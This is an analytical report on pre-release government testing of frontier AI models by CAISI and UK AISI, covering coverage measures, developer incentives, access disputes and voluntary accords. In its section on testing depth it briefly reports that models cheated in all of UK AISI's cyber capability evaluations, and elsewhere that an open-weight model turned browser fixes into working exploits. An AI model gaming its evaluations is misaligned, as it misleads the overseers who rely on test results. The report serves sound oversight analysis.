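Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a reason to test models from developers other than the leaders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it cannot take back the copies, so testing before release is the last chance to find a problem while the developer can still keep the model private.

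In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. It later put the average lag behind closed models since January 2026 at four months, or eight index points. The index usually takes nearly seven months to rise eight points, so the size of the lag depends on whether one measures it in time or in points.

The lag seems somewhat longer for cyber abilities. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer exercises. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in UK AISI's earlier tests. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six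 to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

A six-month lag gives governments some warning of what the public will soon be able to download, but a model that far behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly did not yet cover open-source models.

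### The count under each definition

Unless the table gives another date, the counts are for the end of August 2026.

| Definition | Count | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that have led the capabilities index since March 2023 | 3 | Low, although the order at any moment is often too close to call |
| Developers within six months of the best score | 6 | High: 2 at four months and 8 at seven, and one launch can change the count |
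| Models above 10^25 FLOP | At least 36 | High: 22 more were borderline in 2025, and the forecast for the end of 2026 is 51–119 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | At least 3 | Very high: the forecast for the end of 2026 is 12–38, but few developers publish figures |
| New models in 2026 within a factor of ten of the largest run | About 15 (forecast) | High: the 90% range is 6–29, and the largest run may be secret |
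| Models released in a year by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta | At least 43 | Moderate: the count omits unscored models and some updates |
| Models released in a year by all 13 developers in the index | At least 75 | Moderate to high: the index also misses some developers |

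## How much has been tested before release so far?

Before release, the American or British government tested at least seven of 16 prominent models that large American developers have launched since August 2025. All seven came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The real number could be much higher, because officials in both countries usually decline to name the models they test. CAISI reports more than 40 evaluations and UK AISI more than 30 models tested, but neither total shows how many models were tested before release, because both include later tests.

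### Three measures of coverage

Suppose developers release ten significant models in a year and a government tests eight of them first. Coverage by number is 80%.

That figure gives all ten models equal weight. If each of the two untested models matters four times as much as each tested one, the two together matter as much as the eight tested models combined, and coverage weighted by importance is only 50%.

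A third measure also accounts for how thorough each test was. A full test scores 1, a quick look 0.25 and no test 0. If four of the eight models had a full test and four had a quick look, the scores add up to 5 out of a total weight of 16, or 31%.

In the formulas below, *N* is the number of significant models, *w* is a model's weight, *d* is the depth of its test, and *t* is 1 if the model was tested and 0 if not.

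| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| By number | Σt ÷ N | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| By importance | Σ(w × t) ÷ Σw | 8 ÷ 16 = 50% |
| By importance and depth | Σ(w × d) ÷ Σw | 5 ÷ 16 = 31% |

The number of significant models is uncertain. If it is between 10 and 20, eight tests would cover 40% to 80% of them. If outsiders can confirm only six of the eight tests, the low end falls to 30%. Narrowing that range would require agreement on which models are significant and a public list of the ones tested, rather than more careful testing.

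Weights are hardest to set for the untested models, because a test would have been the best evidence of how much each one mattered. An analyst can use a substitute, such as a benchmark score or the number of users, but it can be badly wrong. For example, Mythos Preview would have had a weight of zero if the weights were based on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

The depth of testing has no natural unit either, and tests differ enormously. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists methods that range from automatically marked questions to studies of what people can do with a model's help. The institute does not use every method in every domain. Studies of people can measure effects that quiz questions cannot. In one of the institute's studies, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared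 with people who used only the internet.

Safeguard tests show the same problem. UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, so all of them would have failed a pass-or-fail test. But for certain kinds of malicious request, the effort its experts needed to find those weaknesses differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

Two tests with identical tasks can differ in depth. UK AISI reported in 2026 that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score can be misleading unless someone examines how the model got it.

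### What the official totals include

On 5 May 2026, NIST reported CAISI's total as "more than 40 such evaluations". The preceding sentence mentions evaluation before release, assessment after deployment and other research, so "such" could refer to any of them. NIST confirmed only that some of the evaluations involved models that were still unreleased. It also did not define an evaluation, so testing one model for cyber abilities and later for biology could count as one evaluation or two.

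At least five models that CAISI had before release can be identified: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.5. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's confirmation that it gave the model to the American government before launch for national security testing. *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul that draws on Euronews, mentions this confirmation and adds that the authorities had not specified which models they tested.

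If each of the five counted as one evaluation, they would make up about an eighth of the total. Tests of DeepSeek's models after release presumably account for some of the rest. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may have contributed little, since NIST announced their agreements on the same day as the total, but CAISI could have tested their models earlier by private arrangement.

A month later, administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the June executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the announcement of the three new agreements. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Testing seems to have continued as before, according to two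 sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so the lack of published results since June is poor evidence that no tests took place.

Britain's total has a different weakness, which is that officials don't seem to have updated it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that UK AISI had tested over 30 models, some before deployment and some after (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, on Parallel Parliament, an online record of parliamentary business). He gave the same total six months later (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), although the institute had examined at least Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview by then. The figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

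Some of the 30 models must have been released before UK AISI tested them, because the *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 onwards and the institute did not exist until November 2023. The institute also tests open-source models, which anyone can obtain after release. Its report combines results to show trends and avoids comparing named developers, so outsiders cannot use it to tell which models were tested before release. Before that report, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

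Ministers have defended this secrecy. In response to a parliamentary question in January 2026 about whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan said that the government "does not give a running commentary", for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Those are good reasons to say nothing before a launch, when naming a model could reveal a company's plans, but weaker ones afterwards, when a yes or no would reveal little about the product. Officials may still worry that a public "no" would make a developer less helpful next time.

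### The record for recent releases

The table draws on official statements, UK AISI's posts and press reports. "Not stated" means these sources don't show whether the model was tested before release. "No" means UK AISI's director confirmed that the institute had not received the model. A model marked "Not stated", or missing from the table, may still have been tested, because developers describe some outside tests in their own safety reports. Microsoft has no row because it had no model in Epoch AI's index.

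| Release | UK AISI, before release | CAISI, before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 (August and September 2025) | Tested, timing not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Yes | Not stated |
| Google: Gemini 3 (November 2025) | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI: Grok (as of January 2026) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes, but partners were also using it | Not stated |
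| Meta: Muse Spark (April 2026) | Not stated | Not stated; no agreement at the time |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | Tested, timing not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Yes | Apparently tested, timing unclear |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Probably | Not stated |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | No | Not stated |
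| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Reportedly not | Not stated |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon (autumn 2026) | Under test in October, after its announcement | Not stated |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | Yes | Not stated |

The "Yes" entries rest on different kinds of evidence. UK AISI described the Opus 4.5 it tested as a "pre-release snapshot". According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. The Cabinet Office confirmed the GPT-6 Astra test to IT Pro, which reported it in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

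OpenAI stated that UK AISI had used a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra for its test, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* from TRT Haber. A pre-launch version could still have been tested after the launch, and the same is true for Opus 4.5, but testers would have little reason to start on an outdated version by then.

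GPT-5.6 is rated "Probably" because OpenAI's safety report on it lists vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and developers normally publish such reports at launch. Transformer noted that neither this report nor Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable lists any vulnerabilities found by CAISI. CAISI may still have tested the models, since OpenAI's safety report on o1 also left out the institutes' results. In June, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the company took it offline, and customers may already have been using it when CAISI ran its tests.

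Parliamentary questions can establish little, as the entries for Gemini 3 and Grok show. The question Narayan answered in January presupposed that Google had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and he neither confirmed nor corrected this. When asked separately whether the institute had assessed Grok before launch, he again declined to say which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

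Seven of the 16 models in the table (44%) are confirmed to have been tested before release by at least one of the two governments, or eight (50%) if GPT-5.6 counts. The true share could be as high as 100%, because no model is known to have been missed by both. UK AISI is confirmed to have tested six of the 16 (38%) and may have tested as many as 15 (94%).

The 16 models are not a fair sample of all releases, because ministers and reporters mostly discuss models that attract attention, which are also the ones testers most want. In the year to August 2026, the five American developers in Epoch AI's index released at least 43 scored models. Only five of the seven confirmed tests were of models from that year, so confirmed tests would cover at most about 12% of those developers' releases, though many of those releases were minor versions.

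The lack of a confirmed test before release for any model from Google, xAI or Meta should worry the testers more. How much it matters depends on how broadly the frontier is defined. At the end of August 2026, both developers within four months of the best score had agreements with CAISI. Three of the four developers within five months had known agreements, as did four of the six within six months and four of the eight within seven. These shares are rough upper limits on coverage by developer, because an agreement doesn't oblige a company to submit every model.

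### Why the confirmed record may be too favourable

The British government has a policy against running commentary, but it comments on particular models when it has something good to report. A record built from such statements will therefore overcount successes. The government named Mythos and Fable in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. The September and October statements came while the press was asking whether UK AISI had lost access to American models.

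The clearest failure is Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received the model. Anthropic said it was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That does not fully explain why UK AISI went without it, because Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations and the institute was still able to test it, as Ticong pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

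Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed to Bloomberg the September report that the White House wanted to see new models before UK AISI did. Kelly said Anthropic's decision not to submit its next model was the second time in a month that it had declined to submit one. If American officials do review every new frontier model first, they could cover nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But the report was about which government sees models first, and it didn't list any completed tests.

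Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* countered that withholding one model might be a one-off decision, and suggested judging by what happened next. The evidence since then is mixed. Opus 5.5 reportedly did not reach UK AISI in time, but GPT-6.2 Astra did. In October, Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* names only Gemini 4 Argon.

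Losing Mythos 5.1 reduces UK AISI's coverage by one model in 16. The loss is probably larger if models are weighted by importance, because Anthropic restricted access to the Mythos models over their cyber abilities.

A "Yes" in the table can also hide a timing problem. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took about 15 hours. UK AISI believed the model could do more than the test showed.

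This was a deep test, but the institute published the findings two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, as it and Anthropic did with the 2024 tests. If not, the findings came too late to affect the decision to launch, even though testing began before release.

### Chinese models and the reported exemption

Coverage looks worse once Chinese models are included, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have announced a pre-release test of one. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models after release, and it worked with UK AISI to assess Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. In their preliminary assessment, K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. UK AISI published the assessment that month, after the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its own.

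The White House's August framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models from Chinese companies. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg article published in The Straits Times, reports that officials told American AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August that these models would not be subject to testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were expected to attend. Bloomberg is an established outlet and cited more than one person familiar with the matter, so the report is probably right about what officials said. But it named none of its sources, and outsiders cannot compare their account with the framework, which was still unpublished in September.

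The scope of the exemption is also unclear. Bloomberg's opening refers to Chinese open-weight models, but later passages describe an exemption for all open-weight models. The broader exemption would matter more, because American companies, including OpenAI, also publish open-weight models. A developer could then leave the testing programme by publishing its model's weights, which it can never undo.

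The practical loss for Chinese models is probably small, because the programme is voluntary and none of the five developers with known CAISI agreements is Chinese. Relations with Moonshot were also poor. In July the White House science adviser had accused it of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly extracting data from American models.

The exemption could do more damage to how officials report coverage. Suppose that three of ten significant models are exempt and the government tests the other seven. Officials could truthfully report 100% coverage of the models under the framework, even though the government had tested only 70% of the significant models the public faced. If the exempt models counted for more because nobody could recall them after release, coverage weighted by importance would be below 70%.

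### What a test after release can achieve

Testing a closed model late can still change what users can do with it, because the developer runs the model on computers it controls and can add a safeguard, restrict access or withdraw the model. Some harm may occur before the developer acts, but it can prevent more. Anthropic showed how quickly a developer can act when it cut off its two newest systems in June 2026.

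The developer has no such power over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But testers gain some freedom, because they need no one's permission, face no launch date and can alter the model as an attacker would. In October 2026 UK AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but the institute found that fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can do, might undo it. Testers could not have checked this if they had only been able to send questions to the developer's computers.

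Late results can also help people defend against a model. After the GPT-6.2 Astra test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. That advice would have been just as useful if the model had come from a Chinese company that published its weights, and perhaps more useful, because OpenAI's public version has protections that the tested version lacked.

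Governments also get some warning about open-weight models from testing closed ones, because open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months in UK AISI's tests. On that basis, officials who tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have expected a downloadable equivalent between August and November. MLex reported that a senior UK AISI official told an audience that open-source models would probably catch up with Mythos within months. A government that tests the leading closed models thoroughly can therefore prepare for many open-weight models that it won't get to test before release.

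The method depends on open-weight developers staying behind in every dangerous ability. Their lag in cyber has been shrinking, which reduces the warning time. An average lag can also hide a model that trails overall but leads in one field, such as biology. If such a model came from a developer outside the testing agreements, the government's first test would come after the weights were public.

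## Why do developers hand over unreleased models?

Developers cooperate mainly because a test is a small burden if it runs alongside their launch preparations, while a refusal could damage relations with a government that buys their products and can restrict them. They may also learn something useful from the test. These reasons are strongest for large American companies, and a change in government policy can reverse them. In September 2026, the White House gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to withhold models from UK AISI.

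### When does submitting a model pay?

A developer that considers only its own interests should submit a model when:

F + R > A + D × v

*F* is the value of the findings to the developer, and *R* is the expected cost of refusing. *A* is the cost of giving access, including staff time and the risk of leaks. *D* is the number of days the test delays launch, and *v* is the cost of each day. Because refusing may have no consequences, *R* weights each possible loss by its probability. A 30% chance of losing $100 million in government business counts as $30 million.

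Developers don't publish these amounts, so the figures are hypothetical. Suppose the findings are worth $20 million to a company, refusing has an expected cost of $30 million, and access costs $5 million. Each day of delay costs $10 million. If the company finishes everything else and then waits 10 days for the test, the delay costs $100 million, which brings the total cost to $105 million. The benefit is $50 million, counting the findings and the avoided cost of refusing, so the company should refuse.

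A company rarely launches a model on the day it finishes training. It first has to write documentation, prepare its servers and run its own safety tests. If that work takes 14 days and the government tests the model at the same time, the government's testing delays the launch only if it takes longer than 14 days.

| Government test | Added delay | Cost of submitting | Benefit of submitting | Submit? |
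|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, after launch preparations | 10 days | $105 million | $50 million | No |
| 10 days, alongside them | None | $5 million | $50 million | Yes |
| 17 days, alongside them | 3 days | $35 million | $50 million | Yes |
| 20 days, alongside them | 6 days | $65 million | $50 million | No |

The company would accept up to four and a half days of added delay, so up to a point it cares more about when the test starts than how long it takes. But a model may still change during launch preparations, so the tester may test a different version from the one released, as happened with o1 in 2024.

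The value of a day is the hardest term to estimate. It is less than a day's revenue from the new model, because the old model keeps earning money and some customers will buy later. It could still be large in a close race. The median model to top Epoch AI's index stayed there for about seven weeks. If a rival's next launch date were already fixed, a company that launched 10 days late could lose a fifth of its time in the lead.

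### What developers gain

Government testers can offer knowledge that a company cannot easily buy, such as classified information about how foreign hackers work. They can also find weaknesses, as UK AISI did in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI seems to value the American testers at CAISI too. By August 2026 it had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). OpenAI could have done so because the testing is good, or because it prefers a friendly tester to a stricter regulator.

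Government business probably matters more. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advised clients of the law firm Skadden on the executive order of 2 June. They found no penalty for companies that stayed out of the voluntary scheme, but warned that these companies might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or selection as "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model before the public does. This was a forecast, and they gave no example of a company that had lost a contract this way.

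Cooperation may also earn developers political goodwill, although Anthropic's experience suggests that the effect is small. The company signed a testing agreement in August 2024, but the Trump administration still tried to designate it a "supply chain risk" because it would not change its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May 2026. The dispute was not about testing. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others were trying to give more agencies access to them.

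Developers may also hope that voluntary testing will make a stricter law seem unnecessary. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models internally and with outside experts. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O’Brien wrote that it was unclear whether these promises would become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". They noted that the companies had not explained how test results would affect decisions to release a model.

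Three years later, testing before release is still voluntary in the United States, which is consistent with the hope that promises can prevent a law. The threat of a law may also have encouraged companies to cooperate. In the week that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access, the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing a formal government review of new models. The timing suggests a link, but the companies had presumably been negotiating for some time.

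This protection is unreliable, because a voluntary scheme gives officials experience they can later use to write a compulsory one. Levi and colleagues thought the June scheme could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Despite widespread cooperation with CAISI, the president's new AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

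### What developers risk

A company that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model exposes one of its most valuable secrets. If the testers hold the weights, a thief could steal the whole model from them. Even without the weights, a tester learns what the product can do and roughly when it will launch. The June order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property protection and safeguards against untrustworthy insiders. Skadden's lawyers still advised developers to plan their own protections for the period when the government has access.

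Test results can also be unwelcome. A developer that learns of a serious weakness shortly before launch must either delay the model or knowingly release it with the weakness, which would look bad if someone were later harmed. Officials who see the same results may press for restrictions. A company confident that its model is harmless has little to fear from this, so the risk is greatest for the developers whose models most need testing.

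A delay for testing can also send customers to a rival. Suppose two companies are about to launch similar models, and testing a model would delay its launch by 10 days. Each day of delay costs a company $10 million. Of that, $8 million comes from customers who switch to a rival that launches sooner, and the other $2 million is lost whatever the rival does. With the other figures unchanged, the table shows each company's gain or loss compared with a case where both launch on time and neither loses anything by refusing.

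| | Rival submits | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company submits | −$5 million | −$85 million |
| Company refuses | +$50 million | −$30 million |

Each company does better by refusing, whatever the other does. But if both refuse, each loses $30 million, instead of the $5 million each would lose if both submitted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A government could solve it by raising the expected cost of refusing by more than $55 million, or by fitting the test into launch preparations so that submitting no longer delays the launch.

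### The disputes of 2024 and 2025

UK AISI faced these problems of access and delay early. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that leading AI companies wanted the British government to explain what its tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk.

In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection was reasonable, since a second test adds cost and may find little that the first one missed. But two years later Meta still had no testing agreement with the American institute.

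The main complaint in 2025 came in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Time reported that the company had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Testing after release lets a developer benefit from the findings and appear cooperative without risking a delay. UK AISI could not penalise the company, so the main consequence for Google was bad publicity five months after launch.

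### Mythos Preview and the risk of showing too much

Mythos Preview was good enough at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that American officials considered it a national security risk. Anthropic had limited access to about 50 companies and wanted to expand it to 120. By May 2026 the White House opposed the expansion, mainly for security reasons. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the additional companies and government customers, which Anthropic denied. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

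The case showed other developers that the government might object to their plans once it knew how capable a model was. In the inequality, that possibility raises the cost of access. A company that expected a 20% chance of losing $200 million in sales to such an objection would add $40 million to the cost of submitting. In the earlier example, where a test alongside launch preparations costs $5 million and brings a benefit of $50 million, the company would still submit, but its net benefit would fall from $45 million to $5 million.

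The case is weaker evidence about testing. Platformer did not attribute the White House's view to a government test, and it isn't publicly known whether CAISI tested Mythos Preview before partners began using it. Dozens of companies were using the model, so officials would soon have learned what it could do even without a test. Withholding a model from testers would therefore gain a developer only a few weeks, unless the developer planned to use it only internally.

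The White House's concern about Mythos also gave all developers more reason to hand over their models, because officials became more likely to notice and resent a refusal. A year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed worries about AI safety as "hand-wringing". After Mythos, the same administration was arranging to test models before release.

### The request to let American agencies test first

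In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, Mint reported. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

This reason is sensible in principle, because a model that can find weaknesses in government networks is more dangerous before the government has fixed them, and each additional organisation with access slightly increases the risk of a leak. But only months earlier, UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 before its release, and fixing every weakness could take far longer than a developer would wait.

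The desire for good relations with government had been a reason to share models, but the request made it a reason to withhold them from UK AISI. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes the companies as having to choose between withholding their models from one of the world's best-funded government testers and risking the White House's displeasure. A company that wanted good relations with both governments had to disappoint one of them, and only the American government could restrict its exports or cancel large contracts.

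Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1. It said it was working with the American government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. Business Standard, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation. OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

The policy lasted a few weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without offending the White House. The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that Britain would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models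 Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he told Bloomberg, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." His caution seems justified, because UK AISI lost access even though its testing methods, staff and relations with the developers had not changed, and it regained access through diplomacy.

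### What the autumn accord adds

While British officials were trying to restore that access, the White House was encouraging developers to arrange their own oversight. Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* shows that its title includes both "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though some reports use only one or the other.

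The companies promised four layers of checks. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord at length. Each company will:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it as well
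- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results

None of the four layers gives a government tester access to a model, before or after release. The outside auditor comes closest, but it assesses whether the company's controls work, and a company could have excellent controls and still be wrong about what its model can do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

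The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) argued that the June order had set up a voluntary system for the government to scrutinise models, and that the accord apparently moved in the opposite direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing". The two can operate together, and the accord did not cancel CAISI's agreements. But a developer that refuses CAISI can now answer critics by pointing to its private auditor, which probably makes refusing easier.

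The accord and the testing agreements also have different participants. Microsoft has a testing agreement, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no announced testing agreement. The accord let Meta make a public safety commitment without handing over a model.

The accord is not legally enforceable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. One open question is who checks compliance. In November the Associated Press found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. At the December meeting on carrying out the accord, CNA reported, the companies agreed to aim for a board committee to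 review compliance by 31 January 2027, so the first reviewers would be their own directors.

The signatories accepted that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified only these steps, American law would require private audits and leave government testing voluntary.

### Does refusing give a developer away?

One argument for voluntary testing is that a developer with a safe model would want to prove it is safe, so outsiders can assume the worst about a developer that refuses. If so, companies would submit their models without legal pressure.

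The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the logic in 1981, for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Suppose five companies have models that would score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test, where 5 is best. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average score of 3. The companies with 4 and 5 then gain by revealing their results. Buyers now know that the silent companies average 2, so the company with 3 reveals its result too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the company with 2 follows. Only the worst company has nothing to gain from revealing its result, and buyers can infer its score because it is the only one still silent.

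The argument assumes buyers know that every silent company could have revealed its score. In 1985 another economist, Ronald Dye, analysed what happens when some companies can't. Suppose every safety score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Each company has a probability *q* of being able to reveal its score, and outsiders can't tell which companies are able to. The average score of the silent companies is then 100s ÷ (1 + s), where s = √(1 − *q*). A company whose score is below this average does better by staying silent, even if it could reveal the score.

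| Chance that a company could have revealed its score | Average score of silent companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 70% | 35 |
| 50% | 41 |

If 100% of companies are able to speak, silence is as damaging as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. If only 50% are, outsiders assume that a silent company scores 41, not much below the overall average of 50. The worst 41% of the companies able to speak can then stay silent without outsiders being able to tell them from those that had no choice.

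Outsiders usually don't know which frontier AI developers could have announced a government test. If a developer releases a model without mentioning one, the model may not have been significant enough to need testing, or the testers may have been too busy. The government may have asked the developer to wait, as it apparently did with Mythos 5.1, or the developer may have submitted the model without either side announcing it. Only seven of 16 prominent recent releases have a confirmed test, so silence is common and outsiders can infer little from it.

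Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on sellers proving how good their products are, but even an announced test shows only that the developer was willing to submit its model. Outsiders can't tell whether the model did well or badly unless someone publishes the results, which CAISI no longer does.

Governments can draw conclusions more easily than the public because they know which companies have submitted which models. Even the public could see that Meta had no agreement, because there are few major American developers and the government had announced agreements with the others. But this didn't show that Meta had a dangerous model. Its models were probably weaker than its rivals', and the company may have thought a test wasn't worth the trouble.

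The argument therefore works best for well-known companies that sell their models openly. It is weakest for a new developer or a model that a company uses only internally, because officials may not know the model exists.

### How voluntary is the American scheme?

The June 2026 order states clearly that its scheme is voluntary. It does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, formerly the president's chief AI adviser, cited this clause when critics warned that the scheme could become the equivalent of drug licensing.

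Mowshowitz considered the clause almost meaningless. He called the scheme a de facto mandatory licensing requirement and expected every developer with a relevant model to take part, because the consequences of refusing the president would be too severe. He also worried that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners to favour some companies, or delay a release for longer than set out in the order. He still preferred the order to no scheme, but wanted Congress to replace it with a law.

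The clause prevents an agency from using this order as its authority to require a licence, but it leaves the government's other powers untouched. Officials did not need a licensing law to issue the order that cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic systems in June, or to try to label the company a supply chain risk. Neither action was a punishment for refusing a test, but a company deciding whether to refuse one would have had good reason to consider both.

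Reports of the UK AISI dispute reflect this uncertainty. Most described the White House as asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models, but NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg story, described a policy that "required White House approval first". A company may not see much difference between a request and a requirement when the government has so much power over it.

Meta's case counts against Mowshowitz's reading, at least so far. Meta stayed out of the testing agreements for weeks after Trump signed the order, and the only reported consequences were emails and unfavourable press coverage. If testing were truly mandatory, Meta would have had to submit a model or pay a penalty. Officials may have been patient because Meta's model was not among the most capable, so the first refusal by a company with a leading model would be a better test.

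How voluntary the scheme feels to a company also depends on what it could lose by refusing. In the example where a 10-day test delays the launch by 10 days, the company would submit only if the expected cost of refusing exceeded $85 million. A developer with $1 billion of federal business would submit if it saw a 9% chance of losing it all. A developer with $50 million of federal business would refuse even if it were certain to lose every contract, and a Chinese developer with no federal business would have even less reason to cooperate.

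## How many models can a government test in time?

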